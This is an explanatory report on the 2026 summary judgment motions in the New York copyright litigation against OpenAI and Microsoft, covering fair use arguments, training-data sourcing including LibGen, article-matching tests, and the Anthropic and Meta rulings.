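# The September 2026 summary judgment motions in The New York Times copyright case against OpenAI and Microsoft

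## The case, the parties and what the judge is asked to decide

*In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* is a group of lawsuits before the federal trial court in Manhattan. News publishers and book authors accuse OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Microsoft, its partner and investor, of copying their work without permission to build AI products. On 4 September 2026 the two companies asked the judge, Sidney Stein, for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial. They want him to hold that training language models on articles and books is fair use, the defence in section 107 of the US Copyright Act that makes some unlicensed copying lawful. The publishers and the authors filed motions asking him to hold the opposite. Cader (2026) reported in *Authors, OpenAI File for Summary Judgement In New York Infringement Case* that the books plaintiffs have one set of motions and the news plaintiffs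 another. There are six motions in all: two from OpenAI, two from Microsoft, one from the publishers and one from the authors.

In its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) against the authors, OpenAI argues that training extracted statistical patterns of language, that ChatGPT shows users no meaningful portion of any book, and that the authors have suffered no harm that copyright law recognizes. In a second memorandum of the same title (2026), against the publishers, OpenAI adds that nobody owns facts and that a model that answers a question in its own words has taken only facts, an argument that suits news better than novels. Microsoft likewise told the court that using books and articles to train the model behind Copilot, its AI assistant, is fair use, according to Law360's *Microsoft Says Feeding Books And News To AI Is Fair Use*.

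In a 92-page brief summarized by PPC Land (2026), a digital marketing trade publication, the publishers respond that the companies copied whole archives and then sold products that answer the questions readers used to bring to news sites. The authors want a ruling that the companies pirated their books, copied them for training and traded them with each other "as currency", according to the Authors Guild (2026), the writers' organization that leads their suit. Both sides blacked out large parts of the public versions, and most of the figures still legible are ones that one party chose to put forward.

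### How the suits came together

The authors sued first, when the Guild and more than a dozen writers filed on 19 September 2023. Other writers brought similar suits, making seven in all. Each was a proposed class action, in which a few named people sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. In May 2025 Stein told them to combine their complaints into one. The thirteen authors who now lead it include David Baldacci, Jonathan Franzen, John Grisham, George R.R. Martin and Jodi Picoult. They and the related entities that own some of the copyrights are suing over 212 books, most of them fiction. The class was still only a proposal when OpenAI filed its motion, so a ruling on these motions would directly decide the claims over those 212 books and leave open how many other authors could rely on it.

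The New York Times Company sued OpenAI and Microsoft on 27 December 2023. The Southern District of New York's *Opinion* of April 2025 shows that the complaint included claims of unfair competition and damage to the Times's trademarks, as well as copying. Three more news plaintiffs followed in 2024: The Intercept, an online news outlet; the Daily News group, which publishes eight local papers including the New York Daily News and the Chicago Tribune; and the Center for Investigative Reporting, the nonprofit behind Mother Jones and Reveal. Ziff Davis, which owns CNET, IGN, PCMag and about forty other digital titles, sued OpenAI in April 2025. The publishers' claims in the five suits cover more than 10.8 million articles, including 6,030,928 from the Times published between 1928 and 2024.

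The plaintiffs earn money in different ways, which will matter to the argument about lost readers. The Times depends heavily on subscriptions and keeps much of its work behind a paywall. Ziff Davis mostly does not use paywalls and earns its money from advertising, licensing and commissions from product links. CIR is a nonprofit that also relies on partnerships. Proof that a chatbot hurt one plaintiff would not establish that it hurt the others, and good financial results at the Times are little evidence of how The Intercept has fared.

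The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that a judicial panel brought the publishers' and authors' cases together in 2025, and the Guild dates the transfer to 3 April. This arrangement, called multidistrict litigation, puts related federal suits before one judge for all pretrial matters, while each suit keeps its own parties and claims. The joint docket number is 25-md-3143. Stein decides the main legal questions, and Magistrate Judge Ona Wang handles disputes over evidence. The largest of these disputes ended with OpenAI handing over 20 million anonymized ChatGPT conversations, which experts on both sides have since searched for copied text. The parties finished exchanging evidence in the summer of 2026.

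### The seven models

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes how likely each possible continuation is. OpenAI's lawyers give the example of "drink red wine with", after which a model might give "chicken" a 35 percent chance and "beef" 20 percent. The model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words converted into numbers. In pretraining, the first stage of building a model, the developer runs the program over excerpts from an enormous body of text, compares its prediction of each next token with the real one, and adjusts the program's internal numbers to reduce the error. The lawsuits concern what that body of text contained, how it was assembled, and what the models produce.

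Seven models are at issue. The oldest is GPT-3, followed by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, each of which also has a Turbo version. The other two are GPT-4o and its smaller version, GPT-4o mini. The authors' combined complaint also named GPT-4V, GPT-4.5, GPT-5 and the "successors" of every model. Stein (2025) struck those references in an *Opinion & Order* of 27 October because he had told the authors to add no new products. He also refused Microsoft's request to remove GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini from the claims against it, writing that the company "slices the baloney too thin".

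Ziff Davis had also sued over newer models. In a second *Opinion & Order*, dated 15 December, Stein (2025) stayed the claims about nine models, from o1 to GPT-5. A stay pauses a claim without dismissing it, so Ziff Davis can resume them later.

OpenAI's current models are therefore outside the case, so no ruling on these motions will decide whether the company trained them lawfully. Stein's reasoning would readily apply to them, though, if OpenAI built them in a similar way from similar material.

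### Which claims are left

Stein had already dismissed some of the claims before anyone moved for summary judgment. His earlier rulings were mostly on motions to dismiss, where a judge assumes that the complaint's allegations are true and decides only whether they would amount to a legal wrong. The survival of a claim at that stage is therefore not evidence that the plaintiff can prove it.

In the April 2025 *Opinion*, which covered the Times, Daily News and CIR suits, Stein kept the core direct infringement claims, including those over copying in 2019 and 2020, which OpenAI had argued were filed after the three-year limit. He also kept the Daily News group's trademark claims and the contributory infringement claims, which sought to hold the companies responsible for infringement by users of their products. He dismissed for good the unfair competition claims and CIR's claim that ChatGPT's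 "abridgments" of its articles were infringing copies. He reasoned that an abridgment resembling an article only in its facts and ideas is not substantially similar to it in the legal sense. OpenAI now relies on that passage in its fair use brief.

Stein allowed only some of the claims about copyright management information, which is the identifying data attached to a work, such as its author, title and copyright notice. Section 1202 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) forbids removing this information in certain circumstances. Stein let the Daily News group and CIR sue OpenAI for removal. He dismissed the Times's removal claim against OpenAI and all three plaintiffs' removal claims against Microsoft, but left them free to try again. The Times evidently did, since OpenAI's September brief cites the Times's third amended complaint in responding to the removal claim. In the December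 2025 order, Stein dismissed Ziff Davis's claim for unjust enrichment and its theory that OpenAI circumvented an access control by ignoring robots.txt, the file that lists what a website allows automated crawlers to fetch. He let Ziff Davis's contributory infringement and copyright management information claims go forward.

Judge Stein narrowed the case further in two orders on 6 August 2026. *Judge Stein denies News Plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement claim* (2026), a post on ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a blog that follows these cases, quotes both orders. The publishers had given up their existing contributory infringement theory after the Supreme Court changed the standard in *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment*. Stein dismissed that theory and the trademark dilution claims with prejudice, meaning the publishers cannot bring them again. The exception was Ziff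 Davis's claims about the stayed newer models, which he dismissed without prejudice. He also refused to let The Times and the Daily News group plead a new contributory theory against Microsoft, because they lacked good cause to add one so late in the case.

That leaves direct infringement as the main claim in the news cases, alongside the removal claim. The Times also pleaded vicarious infringement, under which a company is liable for copying that it could have controlled and that it profited from. Neither the April 2025 nor the August 2026 ruling dismissed that claim. The authors' complaint has no DMCA count, but it does contain what OpenAI calls a "download claim", the allegation that OpenAI infringed by downloading the books, whatever it later did with them. OpenAI tried to have that claim struck in 2025 and failed. The claim could matter a great deal, because a judge might find that the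 training was lawful but that the way OpenAI got the books was not.

The six motions divide the ground as follows.

| Who filed it, and in which cases | What they want Stein to rule |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, books | Pretraining on the books was fair use, and downloading them was part of that same use |
| OpenAI, news | Pretraining was fair use; so was ChatGPT's web browsing, or else the publishers impliedly licensed it; the claim over removed copyright information fails |
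| Microsoft, books | Training on the books was fair use, and Microsoft should have judgment |
| Microsoft, news | Microsoft wins on every claim in the Times's third amended complaint and the Daily News group's first amended complaint |
| News plaintiffs | The defendants are liable for copying when they acquired articles and trained on them, and Microsoft also for fetching articles to answer questions and for its products' outputs; fair use fails; three elements of the removal claim are proved; statutory damages run per article |
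| Authors | OpenAI and Microsoft infringed by pirating, copying and exchanging the books; fair use fails |

The opposing motions do not cover all the same claims. OpenAI wants a decision now on Browse, its name for ChatGPT's web search function. The publishers say the equivalent claims against OpenAI are not ripe because Stein has yet to resolve a pending sanctions motion, so they press them only against Microsoft. They hold back their claims about ChatGPT's outputs for the same reason. OpenAI notes that any allegation that a particular answer copies a particular article would need a separate analysis. Neither side has therefore squarely asked the judge to decide whether specific ChatGPT answers infringe, and even a complete victory for OpenAI on its own motion might not settle that question.

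Granting the publishers' motion in full would also leave some articles for a jury, because the publishers ask for judgment only on those whose text matches the defendants' copies closely enough to pass a numerical test. Their brief lists a fifth stage of copying, after acquisition, training, fetching and output, but its description is redacted.

### The test for ruling without a trial

Under Rule 56 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a judge grants summary judgment when there is "no genuine dispute as to any material fact" and the law entitles the moving party to win. A fact is material if it could change the outcome. A dispute is genuine if a reasonable jury could side with the party opposing the motion.

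Stein can deny both sides' motions. He must consider each one separately and read the disputed evidence in favour of the side opposing it. For example, an economist working for OpenAI found that adopting ChatGPT did not reduce people's visits to the publishers' sites, and the publishers' experts dispute that analysis. Stein must allow for a jury that believes the publishers' experts when he considers OpenAI's motion, and one that believes OpenAI's economist when he considers the publishers'. If a reasonable jury could believe either side, and the answer could decide the case, he must deny both motions on that point and the question goes to trial.

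The jury may still have little to decide. OpenAI's lawyers rely on *Google v. Oracle*, the 2021 decision in which the Supreme Court called fair use a mixed question of fact and law and left the ultimate question to the judge. How often ChatGPT repeats articles is a question of fact, but if the parties do not seriously dispute the rate, Stein can decide without a jury whether repetition at that rate defeats fair use as a matter of law. OpenAI also cites several decisions from the Second Circuit, the appeals court above Stein, that upheld fair use on summary judgment, including the 2015 ruling that Google's scanning of millions of books was fair use. But in *Hachette v. Internet Archive* (2024), the same court rejected the defence for a service that let people read copyrighted books in full for free.

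Fair use is an affirmative defence, meaning a reason why copying that would otherwise infringe is lawful, so the copier must prove it. OpenAI accepts this but reads *Hachette* as requiring the copyright owner first to identify a market that the law protects and that the copying has harmed. The publishers disagree. PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026) summarizes their opposition brief, in which they argue that the defendants bear the burden of proof on market harm.

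If there is little evidence either that harm occurred or that it didn't, the side with the burden of proof loses the point. The burden also means that the two sides must show different things to win their motions. OpenAI has to show that no reasonable jury could reject the facts its defence depends on, whereas the publishers can defeat that defence by showing that OpenAI lacks adequate evidence for something it must prove.

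### The four factors

Under Section 107, the judge must weigh four factors. The first is the purpose and character of the copying, which includes why the copier did it, how far that purpose differs from the original's, and whether the use was commercial. Courts call a use transformative when it has a further purpose or a different character, and the greater the difference, the more this factor favours the copier. A commercial motive counts against fair use but does not rule it out.

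The second factor is the nature of the original work. Copying a factual, published work is easier to excuse than copying an imaginative or unpublished one. The third is how much of the work the copier took and how important that part was, given what the copier's purpose required. Copying a whole work can be fair use if the purpose required all of it and the public never sees the copy. The fourth is the effect on the market for the original, or on its value. One such effect is the loss of a subscriber who cancels because a chatbot reproduces the articles. Much of the dispute in this case is about whether the law should also count the loss of readers who only wanted the facts, the competition novelists face from machine-written novels, or licence fees that OpenAI never paid.

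The Supreme Court has said that the list of factors is not exhaustive and that some factors matter more in some settings than in others, so judges do not simply count how many favor each side. OpenAI claims all four in both sets of cases, but its position on the second is stronger against the newspapers than against the novelists. Against the newspapers, its lawyers can point to a table of sports results from 1941. Against George R.R. Martin, they have to argue that the models used only the unexpressive side of his books, meaning the patterns in the language. Stein could rule differently on the news and the books without contradicting himself.

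### After the filings

Stein had set the timetable in March. According to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Summary judgment briefing gets pushed back in OpenAI MDL suit* (2026), he agreed to the parties' request to move the final reply briefs from 16 October to 6 November, and did not set a hearing date. OpenAI and Microsoft have asked for oral argument.

Since September, the parties have been fighting partly over evidence. OpenAI says in its chronology of the case, *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, that the plaintiffs' lawyers cited a study without disclosing that they had funded it. OpenAI moved to strike the study on 23 September. It says the court granted the motion on 6 October and the plaintiffs withdrew the study.

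The parties filed their oppositions on 23 October. The publishers filed a single 76-page brief against both OpenAI and Microsoft, arguing that training and live retrieval serve the same purpose as their articles, delivering news to readers. OpenAI filed its answer to the authors' motion the same day, largely under seal. Non-parties have also made filings, including the US government, which filed in support of OpenAI's defence the day before the September motions.

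No ruling or hearing date had been reported by early December 2026. Rijo (2026) wrote in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* on 2 November that the publishers were still waiting for a decision, and OpenAI's chronology lists no decision. When the motions were filed, Axios reported in *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* that a decision was likely in "the coming months" and that a trial on whatever remained was possible in 2027.

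## How articles and books were collected for training

OpenAI says a useful language model needs hundreds of billions to tens of trillions of words of training text, so developers turn to the internet. They download the text, clean it, assemble it into datasets and copy those datasets again during training. OpenAI argues that a single purpose, training, justifies every copy. The authors and publishers want Stein to consider the steps separately, starting with how OpenAI got the text. Some of the articles came from an archive with a restrictive licence, and some of the books came from a website that distributes pirated copies.

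### Articles from the web and from the Times's archive

OpenAI says it gathered many kinds of text because it wanted a model that could handle many kinds of task, and that it did not set out to collect news. One source was a filtered version of Common Crawl, a nonprofit organization's archive of billions of web pages. OpenAI also built new datasets from other websites, and it accepts that both sources included news articles.

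According to PPC Land, the publishers say OpenAI built the WebText dataset for GPT-2, which is not one of the seven models in the case, and an expanded version, WebText2, for GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. OpenAI also used Common Crawl from GPT-3 onward. The publishers say they never authorized Common Crawl's copying, and that its terms require users of the archive to follow the terms of the websites in it.

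Common Crawl's archive is publicly available, as OpenAI says, but PPC Land notes that it also includes paywalled articles, because the scraper never runs the code that checks for a subscription. Anyone may therefore be able to download articles from the archive that the Times charges people to read. The lack of permission doesn't in itself defeat a fair use defence, but the paywall could matter more, because it would let the publishers argue that OpenAI took for free what readers pay for. The authors make a similar argument about pirated books.

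OpenAI also got Times articles from the Linguistic Data Consortium, which distributes language datasets to researchers. The consortium supplied the New York Times Annotated Corpus, which contains more than 1.8 million articles, nearly everything the paper published between 1 January 1987 and 19 June 2007. The licence allowed only non-commercial linguistic education, research and technology development. About two million of the Times's asserted works date from 1981 or later, so the corpus could account for a large share of them.

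OpenAI had a licence for these copies. If training is fair use, OpenAI did not need the licence to train on the articles, although it might still have broken a contract. Otherwise, the licence would protect OpenAI only for non-commercial work. OpenAI was a tax-exempt nonprofit until 2019, when it set up a profit-making company, so some early experiments might qualify. It would be much harder to argue that the models the company later sold access to were non-commercial work.

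### How many articles OpenAI used

OpenAI says the publishers' own experts contend that it used only 6.3 million of the 10.8 million articles in the news cases for training. It argues that there is no evidence of copying for the other 4.5 million or so.

The Times's own articles number just over six million, or 56 percent of everything the publishers are suing over. This count is separate from the experts' total of 6.3 million, and the two figures are close only by coincidence. The experts' total includes articles from other publishers and may leave out some of the Times's.

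The age of the Times's articles may explain part of the gap. More than 95 percent of them predate OpenAI's founding in 2015, and a crawler is less likely to reach a story from the 1930s than a recent one. If OpenAI is right about the 4.5 million, the publishers' claims over training would shrink considerably, which matters because they want damages for each article. Some of those articles could still be in the case because ChatGPT or Copilot might have fetched them from the web, even if they were never in a training set.

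### How the publishers decide that two texts match

An article in a training set often differs from the version in the publisher's files. An editor may have corrected a date after the crawler copied the page, or the crawler may have missed the last few paragraphs. The publishers therefore need a rule for deciding when a text in the defendants' data is a copy of one of their articles.

The Times and the Daily News group first remove quoted material and all non-letter characters. They then count an article as copied if 80 percent of its three-word sequences appear in the defendants' version and the two texts share a 16-word sequence.

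Suppose an article consists of one sentence: "The city council voted on Tuesday to close the old harbor bridge for repairs until the end of next summer." It has 20 words and therefore 18 three-word sequences, from "the city council" to "of next summer". If the version in the training data differs only in ending with "spring", only the last sequence is missing, so 17 of the 18 match, or 94 percent. The first 19 words are also identical, so this copy passes both parts of the test.

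If the copy ends correctly but has "Monday" instead of "Tuesday", three sequences no longer match: "voted on Tuesday", "on Tuesday to" and "Tuesday to close". The other 15 of the 18, or 83 percent, still match, which is enough. But the copy fails because the longest run of identical words is now the 14 after "Monday".

Real articles are much longer, so one changed word would rarely affect the result. A copy of an 800-word story could lack the last 150 words and still contain 81 percent of the story's three-word sequences. The 16-word requirement protects against false matches. Two reporters covering the same council meeting may both write "the city council voted", but they are unlikely to write the same 16 words in a row unless working from the same press release.

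According to PPC Land, Ziff Davis compares the words in an article with those in another text, ignoring their order. It calls the text an exact match if at least 95 percent of the article's words appear in it, and a revised version if at least 80 percent do and the two have a Jaccard similarity above 50 percent. Jaccard similarity is the number of distinct words they share divided by the total number of distinct words in the two combined.

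The "Monday" copy scores higher. The original sentence has 18 different words, counting "the" once although it appears three times. The copy contains 17 of them, or 94 percent, and just misses being an exact match. The two sentences have 19 different words between them, so their Jaccard similarity is 17 divided by 19, or 89 percent. Ziff Davis would count the copy as a revised version, while the Times would leave that question to the jury.

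A very long web page will contain most of the words in a short article just by chance. The Jaccard condition addresses this because all the other words on the page lower the Jaccard figure. Even so, a test that ignores word order is easier to attack. Ziff Davis publishes many product reviews, and two reviews of the same phone will share a lot of vocabulary, although 80 percent is a high bar for texts that two people wrote independently.

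### The books from LibGen

OpenAI trained its first GPT model, in 2018, on about 7,000 books. It says the books it used for GPT-1 and GPT-2 were self-published. The Authors Guild's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026) says that an OpenAI employee downloaded books from Library Genesis, or LibGen, in October and November 2018, a few months after the first model's release. LibGen is a shadow library, a website that offers unauthorized copies of books. According to the memorandum, two other employees downloaded more after Microsoft invested $1 billion in June 2019. The memorandum also says that OpenAI took millions of books without paying and that it downloaded from another pirate source, but redactions hide the exact numbers and the source's name.

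The US Trade Representative, the government's trade negotiator, had listed LibGen as a "notorious market" for piracy since 2017, and a federal court in Manhattan had ruled against the site that June. The authors say OpenAI's employees knew they were taking books from an illegal site, and they accuse the company of hiding it. OpenAI called the two collections "Libgen1" and "Libgen2" internally, but its research paper on GPT-3 called them "Books1" and "Books2". The authors say OpenAI deleted the files in the summer of 2022 because of legal concerns, and that it has never deleted any other training collection. The deletion came a few months before ChatGPT was released and more than a year before the authors sued.

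OpenAI says it trained GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on the LibGen collections but did not use them for the other five models. GPT-3.5 was the model behind ChatGPT, the product that made OpenAI famous, when it launched in November 2022.

The authors' books may have remained in the training data after OpenAI stopped using LibGen. For its later models, OpenAI used Common Crawl and other public websites, and it concedes that those sites contain some or all of the asserted books, or portions of them. For the purposes of its motion, OpenAI doesn't dispute that it used at least one of the asserted books in pretraining. The authors' motion covers 194 books, while OpenAI counts 212, so even a complete win on that motion would leave some of the books undecided.

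### The Bing Index

OpenAI also received portions of Microsoft's Bing Index, the stored copy of the web behind its search engine. Microsoft says in its *Memorandum of Law In Support Of Motion For Summary Judgment* (2026) in the authors' case that it provided them at OpenAI's request. The authors' expert reported finding 8 of their works in an earlier portion and 24 in a later one. Microsoft calls the evidence inconclusive. It adds that pirated books in the index would prove little, because its crawlers visit the whole web and don't seek out any particular kind of material.

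OpenAI experimented with the early portions to see whether web data would improve its models. Microsoft argues that this was part of training, since a developer has to know which data are useful before training on them. It points out that the authors' expert agreed that the transfer was a step in training, if training is defined broadly.

The authors argue that giving books to another company is a different act from training on them. Copyright gives an author a separate right to control distribution, and they say the transfers violated it. They compare the supplier to someone paid to bootleg books for a customer who claims to be a student, and argue that the customer's plans for the books wouldn't excuse the bootlegger. OpenAI replies that the authors' complaint never included a distribution claim, and that any transfers served the same purpose as the rest of the training process.

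The bootlegger comparison fits a search index less well than a folder of novels. Microsoft had already copied the web pages for its search engine, and the books were a tiny part of what it handed over. The comparison would fit much better if the companies exchanged collections of books because they were books, but most of what the authors say about that is redacted.

### Whether downloading was a separate infringement

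In October 2025, Stein refused to strike the authors' download claim, without deciding whether it was right. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Can't Shake Download Claims in Books Copyright Suit* (2025), he let it stay because the authors' earlier complaints already included the basic facts and infringement claims, even though their theory of liability had changed. He now has to decide whether a company with a lawful reason to use a book may download a pirated copy of it.

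The authors rely on *Warhol v. Goldsmith*, the Supreme Court's 2023 decision about a magazine's use of an Andy Warhol portrait based on another artist's photograph. They read it as requiring a judge to consider each use of a work separately. On that reading, downloading a novel is one use and training on it is another, and by downloading, OpenAI got what a paying customer gets, without paying. The authors cite decisions against people who downloaded music in the Napster era, and the Second Circuit's observation in *Hachette v. Internet Archive* that it is "difficult to compete with free". They also quote Judge William Alsup, who wrote in *Bartz v. Anthropic* that piracy of books available for purchase is "inherently, irredeemably infringing", even when the copier immediately makes transformative use of them.

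OpenAI and Microsoft answer that the download had no purpose separate from training. Under Section 107, a judge considers the purpose of "the use", and OpenAI says it downloaded the books only to train GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. In the Google Books case, the authors argued that scanning a print book to make a digital one was not transformative. OpenAI points out that the Second Circuit judged the scanning as part of the whole project, which it approved because the purpose was to build a search tool. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria took the same approach to books that Meta had downloaded from LibGen. Microsoft adds that if OpenAI had got the same books somewhere else, it would have used them in the same way and the models would have had the same effect on the market.

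Google Books is a weaker precedent for copying from pirated sources than OpenAI suggests. Google scanned print books that libraries had supplied, so the court had no reason to ask whether a good purpose excuses a pirated source. OpenAI also cites two decisions from the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for California and other western states. In *Sony v. Connectix*, a company copied PlayStation software to make a program that could run PlayStation games on a computer. Sony complained that the company had downloaded an illicit copy, but the court still found fair use. In *Perfect 10 v. Amazon*, the court accepted a search engine's thumbnail images even though some came from infringing websites. These cases show that an infringing source does not always defeat a fair use defence, but neither decision binds Stein. Microsoft itself says the leading cases treated the source of the copies as mere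 background, which does not necessarily mean the courts decided it was irrelevant.

The authors' precedents don't fully match this case either, because the people in them copied works for the same reason others buy them. People used Napster to get music to listen to. In *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco*, another of the authors' main cases, the Second Circuit refused to excuse a company whose researcher photocopied journal articles for his files. The authors cite it to show that a general purpose such as research doesn't justify every copy made along the way. But the researcher wanted the articles at hand to read, as any subscriber would, whereas OpenAI did not download novels for its employees to read.

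OpenAI's purpose explains why it needed copies of the books, but not why it needed to get them for free. The authors say OpenAI knew it could have bought or licensed them. Training may be a new way to use a novel, but a developer still has to get a copy, and selling copies is the authors' ordinary business. Microsoft is right that downloading the books for free made no difference to what the model learned, but it did affect whether anyone was paid for them.

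The lost payment may be very small. If OpenAI had bought one copy of each book in the suit, each author would have received royalties on a few sales. The authors reply that the fourth fair use factor also requires a judge to ask what would happen if everyone did the same thing, and that nobody would buy books if anyone could lawfully download them for free. They are plainly right if "everyone" means all readers, but if it means only companies that train models, the loss might be one sale per company per book, because a ruling for OpenAI wouldn't let anyone download a novel to read it.

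The authors also have evidence of a less direct harm. Their expert Mark Seeley says that piracy costs authors hundreds of millions of dollars a year and that OpenAI's example encouraged other AI companies to use shadow libraries. He quotes shadow libraries as saying that they were dying until AI companies contacted them about training on their data. The dollar figure covers piracy in general, so it is weak evidence of how much OpenAI cost authors. The shadow libraries also have an interest in sounding important. But if their account is accurate, demand from AI companies helped sustain sites where readers download books instead of buying them, which could cost authors far more than OpenAI's own unpaid copies.

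OpenAI and the authors suing it also disagree about whether it used the files for other purposes. Alsup's ruling against Anthropic, which later agreed to a $1.5 billion settlement, concerned books downloaded to build a permanent, general-purpose library. OpenAI says there is no evidence that it did anything similar, and that its sole purpose in downloading the books is undisputed. The authors say OpenAI put their books to "multiple other uses" and compare part of the copying to keeping an archive, but redactions hide the details. OpenAI kept some of the books from late 2018 until the summer of 2022 and trained models on them for part of that time, so the dates alone don't prove either account.

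This factual dispute would matter less if Stein accepted the authors' legal argument in full, since downloading pirated books would then be infringement however OpenAI used them. If he follows Chhabria instead, he will have to look at what OpenAI did with the books. Copies that went straight into training would probably be judged the same way as the training itself. Copies kept for other reasons would be harder to defend, and if the evidence on that point is mixed, a jury would decide it. Neither side cites a Second Circuit decision on a transformative use that began with a download from a pirate site, so Stein has more freedom here than either side suggests in its brief.

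### Whether bad faith matters

The authors present evidence that OpenAI employees knew LibGen was illegal and that the company disguised the names of the datasets. This makes OpenAI look bad, but it isn't clear how much it should matter to fair use, because courts have disagreed for decades about whether a copier's bad faith counts against the defence.

The best support for considering how OpenAI obtained the books is *Harper & Row v. Nation Enterprises* (1985). *The Nation* had published excerpts from former president Gerald Ford's memoir before the book came out. The Supreme Court considered the propriety of the magazine's conduct and noted that it had "knowingly exploited a purloined manuscript". The comparison with LibGen is limited because *The Nation* printed passages that people wanted to read from an unpublished book, while the authors' books were already on sale and OpenAI did not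 publish the files it downloaded.

In *NXIVM v. Ross Institute* (2004), critics of a self-improvement company had quoted from its confidential course manual. A divided Second Circuit panel considered bad faith under the first fair use factor, but found that the transformative purpose outweighed it. Judge Dennis Jacobs thought bad faith should not count at all, writing that fair use is not something "earned by good works and clean morals". In *Google v. Oracle* (2021), the Supreme Court also expressed skepticism about whether bad faith has any role in fair use, but did not rule it out. Stein therefore probably still has to follow *NXIVM* and give bad faith some weight.

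Microsoft argues that how the books were obtained should carry almost no weight in deciding fair use. It reasons that everyone who relies on fair use copied without permission, so an owner's objection can't be enough to defeat the defense. It also says that authors can sue the pirate sites, and cites a 2024 injunction against LibGen. That injunction does little for an author whose book OpenAI had already downloaded, and courts had been trying to shut LibGen down since before OpenAI used it.

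The authors' main complaint about the downloading is that OpenAI avoided buying the books. That would be true even if its employees had honestly believed LibGen was legal, so the authors' case on this point doesn't depend on bad faith. The employees' knowledge could matter more if OpenAI loses, because the law allows higher damages for wilful infringement.

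## What the 2025 Anthropic and Meta rulings decided

Two federal judges in San Francisco ruled on pirated books and language models in June 2025, two days apart. Both found that training on books was fair use, and OpenAI relies heavily on their rulings. But they disagreed about pirated copies and about whether competition from machine-written books counts as harm. Each judge also made remarks that he did not need to decide his case. Such remarks carry less weight than the holding, which is the part of a ruling that determines the result. The parties in New York quote both the holdings and the remarks.

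### Bartz v. Anthropic

The novelist Andrea Bartz and the nonfiction writers Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson sued Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbot, in August 2024. According to the *Order on Fair Use* (2025) from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books in 2021 and 2022, at least five million of them from LibGen. In 2024 it also started buying print books, often second-hand. Its contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away. Anthropic put the pirated and scanned copies in a central library that it planned to keep "forever", and its engineers chose different sets of books from it to train different models.

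Only Anthropic had moved for summary judgment, so Judge William Alsup accepted the authors' version of the facts. He assumed that the models had memorized books almost word for word, that Anthropic had chosen the authors' books for the quality of the writing, and that it could have trained the models without them. He still ruled that the training was fair use.

On the first factor, Alsup called the training "spectacularly" transformative. He compared it to a person reading the modern classics, memorizing them and then writing in a blend of their styles. The second factor favored the authors because their books were expressive. On the third, Anthropic had copied entire books, but training a model takes billions of words, and Alsup thought using any one book was about as reasonable as using another.

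The authors made two arguments about market harm, the fourth fair use factor. Alsup assumed that Claude would lead to an explosion of competing works, as they argued, but said their complaint was no different from objecting to teaching schoolchildren to write well. He also assumed that a market for licensing books as training data could develop, but held that the Copyright Act does not entitle authors to it.

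The ruling relied on the fact that the authors did not claim Claude had ever given a user an infringing copy of their work. Anthropic had put filtering software between its models and the public. Alsup returned to the absence of infringing outputs under three of the four fair use factors, and said that such outputs would make it a different case. His order therefore supports a developer whose model has memorized books if users never see the copies, but it offers less support if the chatbot sometimes repeats passages to users, as OpenAI accepts ChatGPT has done on rare occasions.

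Anthropic lost on the pirated library. Alsup held that building a general-purpose library was a separate use from training, and that each pirated copy replaced one Anthropic could have bought. Anthropic had also kept books it had decided never to train on again. Alsup allowed the scanned library because each scan replaced a paper copy Anthropic owned. Authors earn nothing when someone buys a used book, so under his ruling a developer can lawfully build a library from used books without paying their authors.

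The author plaintiffs in New York quote Alsup's statement that pirating a book on sale is always infringing. That statement was not part of his holding, and he added immediately afterwards that he did not need to decide the case on that rule. His holding would help the plaintiffs only if the evidence shows that OpenAI kept its LibGen books for something other than training.

### The Anthropic settlement

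Alsup ordered a trial over the pirated library, but the parties settled in August 2025 before it took place and published the terms in September. Anthropic agreed to pay about $1.5 billion, or roughly $3,100 per work. *Bartz et al. v. Anthropic PBC*, a case summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, says that the deal resolved only Anthropic's past liability for pirated works. *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills, 2026) reports that the court gave its final approval in July 2026. Anthropic also had to destroy the pirated files.

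Anthropic paid the sum for downloading and keeping pirated books. Alsup had already ruled that the training was lawful, so Mills is misleading in treating the sum as a benchmark for developers that train on unlicensed material. If Anthropic had bought the same books second-hand and trained on those, it would have owed the authors nothing under Alsup's ruling. The settlement also did not license future training or settle claims about what Claude writes.

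Anthropic's settlement is a poor guide to how Stein should rule. Alsup had certified a class, so Anthropic faced damages on a huge number of books at once and had good reason to pay even if it expected to win on appeal. But the settlement gives a rough idea of what OpenAI might have to pay if Stein treats the LibGen downloads as a separate infringement and lets the authors sue on behalf of a class. Because the case settled, no appeals court reviewed Alsup's reasoning on training.

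### Kadrey v. Meta

Thirteen authors sued Meta for training its Llama models on their books. Meta had first tried to license books from publishers, then turned to shadow libraries. Unlike in the Anthropic case, both sides moved for summary judgment. In *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*, Chhabria (2025) ruled for Meta on training. He found the use highly transformative, so the authors could win only by showing decisively that it harmed the market for their books.

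The thirteen authors suing Meta argued that Llama could reproduce snippets of their books and that Meta had deprived them of licence fees. Judge Chhabria called both arguments "clear losers", as quoted in Law360's *Meta Beats 'Half-Hearted' Harm Args In AI Fair Use Suit*. Even when given prompts designed to extract training text, Llama produced no more than 50 words from any of their books, too few to replace the book. That figure comes from tests of Meta's models on these books, and Chhabria did not set it as a legal limit for ChatGPT.

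Chhabria rejected the argument about lost licence fees as circular. Anyone who makes fair use of a work without paying deprives the owner of a fee the owner would have liked to charge. If that counted as harm, the fourth factor would favour the owner in every case. He therefore did not count lost fees for a transformative use, and Alsup reached the same result on this point.

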